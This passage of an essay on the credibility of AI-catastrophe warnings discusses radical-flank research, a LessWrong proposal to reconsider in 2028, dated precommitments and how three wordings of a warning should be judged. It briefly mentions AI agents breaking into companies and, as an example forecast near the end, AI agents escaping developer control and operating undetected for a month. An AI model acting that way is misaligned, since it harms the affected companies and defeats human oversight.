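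When the first group used radical methods, support for the moderates rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. Radical demands did not significantly change that support. The first group lost support whether its methods or its demands were radical. In a similar experiment on animal rights, which measured support on a much shorter scale, radical demands cut support for the group making them from 4.46 to 2.53, and radical methods cut it from 3.94 to 2.99.

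For AI, this implies that someone who calls for a worldwide ban may lose support without doing much to help or harm colleagues who want safety tests. Simpson and colleagues caution that reading about the two groups one after the other may have sharpened the contrast, and that opponents could weaken that contrast by persuading the public that the groups are the same. Critics of the AI warnings often do this when they call everyone from StopAI to Hinton a "doomer".

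One of Soares's readers wanted to go further than he did and call people who build advanced AI evil, arguing that the public won't believe in a threat to its children if those warning of it are polite about the people responsible. Another replied that this would end communication with people who might otherwise change their minds. The events of 2026 favour the second view, because Coxon's account gained much of its force from the public support of Hubinger and other Anthropic employees, and people are less likely to support someone who has called them evil.

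### Agreeing in advance when to think again

A dated forecast can do less damage if the forecaster also says what would change their mind. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 LessWrong post, proposed something like this for everyone on the forum who fears AI. If the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", they should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The post compared the idea to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a certain level.

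The author suspected that some of the alarm came from the warners' own distress, which had become attached to a real problem. If so, the danger would always seem to be getting closer, and after each missed date the warners would find reasons to carry on as before. Someone might claim that *AI 2027* had failed to come true because so many people had read it and acted. The author wanted readers to say beforehand how they would tell that explanation from an ordinary mistake.

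Commenters first objected that 2028 was the wrong year. One participant said that most people he knew with short timelines expected the critical period between 2032 and 2037, so they would learn little from a quiet 2028. Another preferred 2032 or 2034, because he expected the growth in computing power to slow around 2030. Kokotajlo replied that he had sincerely expected things to happen as fast as *AI 2027* described, and that he now gave a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028. Others pointed out that slow progress would be evidence about when superintelligence might arrive, but hardly any about how dangerous it would be.

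The wording of the condition has turned out to be a bigger problem than the date. By late 2026, AI agents had broken into several companies, so the situation no longer resembled mid-2025. The agreed condition for reconsidering will therefore probably never be met, even if 2028 passes without a catastrophe. A critic who remembers only the year will then accuse the warners of breaking their promise.

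A commitment would protect credibility better if one person made it, tied it to an observable event and let somebody else judge the outcome. For example, Kokotajlo could say that if AI companies still need human researchers to direct most of their work at the end of 2028, he will halve his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2035 and announce the change as widely as he announced the original forecast. Somebody who frightened people only to get attention would be reluctant to promise that, so the promise would be some evidence of sincerity, though it would not make the forecast more accurate.

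Keeping the promise might also be embarrassing. When Kokotajlo's group moved its dates in January 2026, a Croatian news site headlined its report "AI apocalypse postponed". But listeners who had heard in advance what would lead to a revision would have reason to see it as a promise kept, rather than as the excuse that an unexplained change of date looks like.

### One warning in three wordings

Suppose a warner speaks on 1 January 2027, and by 1 January 2030 no catastrophe has happened and nobody has built a superintelligence. A listener starts out undecided between the warner and a sceptic who puts the ten-year risk at 0.1 per cent. The table applies the updating rule for false alarms to three versions of the warning, assuming that any stated risk is spread evenly over the period.

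| Wording | What the quiet years show | Fair confidence in the warner in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will kill everyone before 2030." | The warning was false | 0% |
| "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036." | Very little, with seven years left | 49% |
| "If anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, it will kill everyone." | Nothing, because nobody has built one | 50% |

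The version that states the catastrophe as certain and gives a date is the easiest to turn into a headline, but it is proved wrong if the date passes without the catastrophe. The warner could say that only the timing was wrong, as many of Tetlock's experts did, and Ehrlich's career suggests that sympathetic listeners might accept this. But opponents could quote the failed prediction for the rest of his life.

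Stating the probability loses the warner almost no credibility or audience, provided listeners don't remember it as a certainty. He can make that mistake less likely by repeating the probability and the year every time he speaks. In 2030, he should also point out that the forecast period has not ended.

Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would not refute the conditional version, which is close to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That is why Barnett and his co-authors called such stories unfalsifiable. Strictly speaking, the charge is wrong, because a superintelligence built with today's methods that left humanity alive would refute the claim. One participant in the LessWrong discussion compared that test to pulling the trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. The critics still have a point, since people who issued the warning could always say that the harmless machine was not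 really a superintelligence.

He can answer the charge by also forecasting an earlier event that follows from the same reasoning. He might say that by the end of 2029 he expects AI agents to escape a developer's control and operate undetected for at least a month. Suppose he gives this an 80 per cent chance and the sceptic gives it 40. If it happens, an undecided listener's confidence in the warner should rise to 67 per cent, and if it doesn't, her confidence should fall to 25. The warner would risk some credibility, but he could also gain some before the catastrophe he is warning about.
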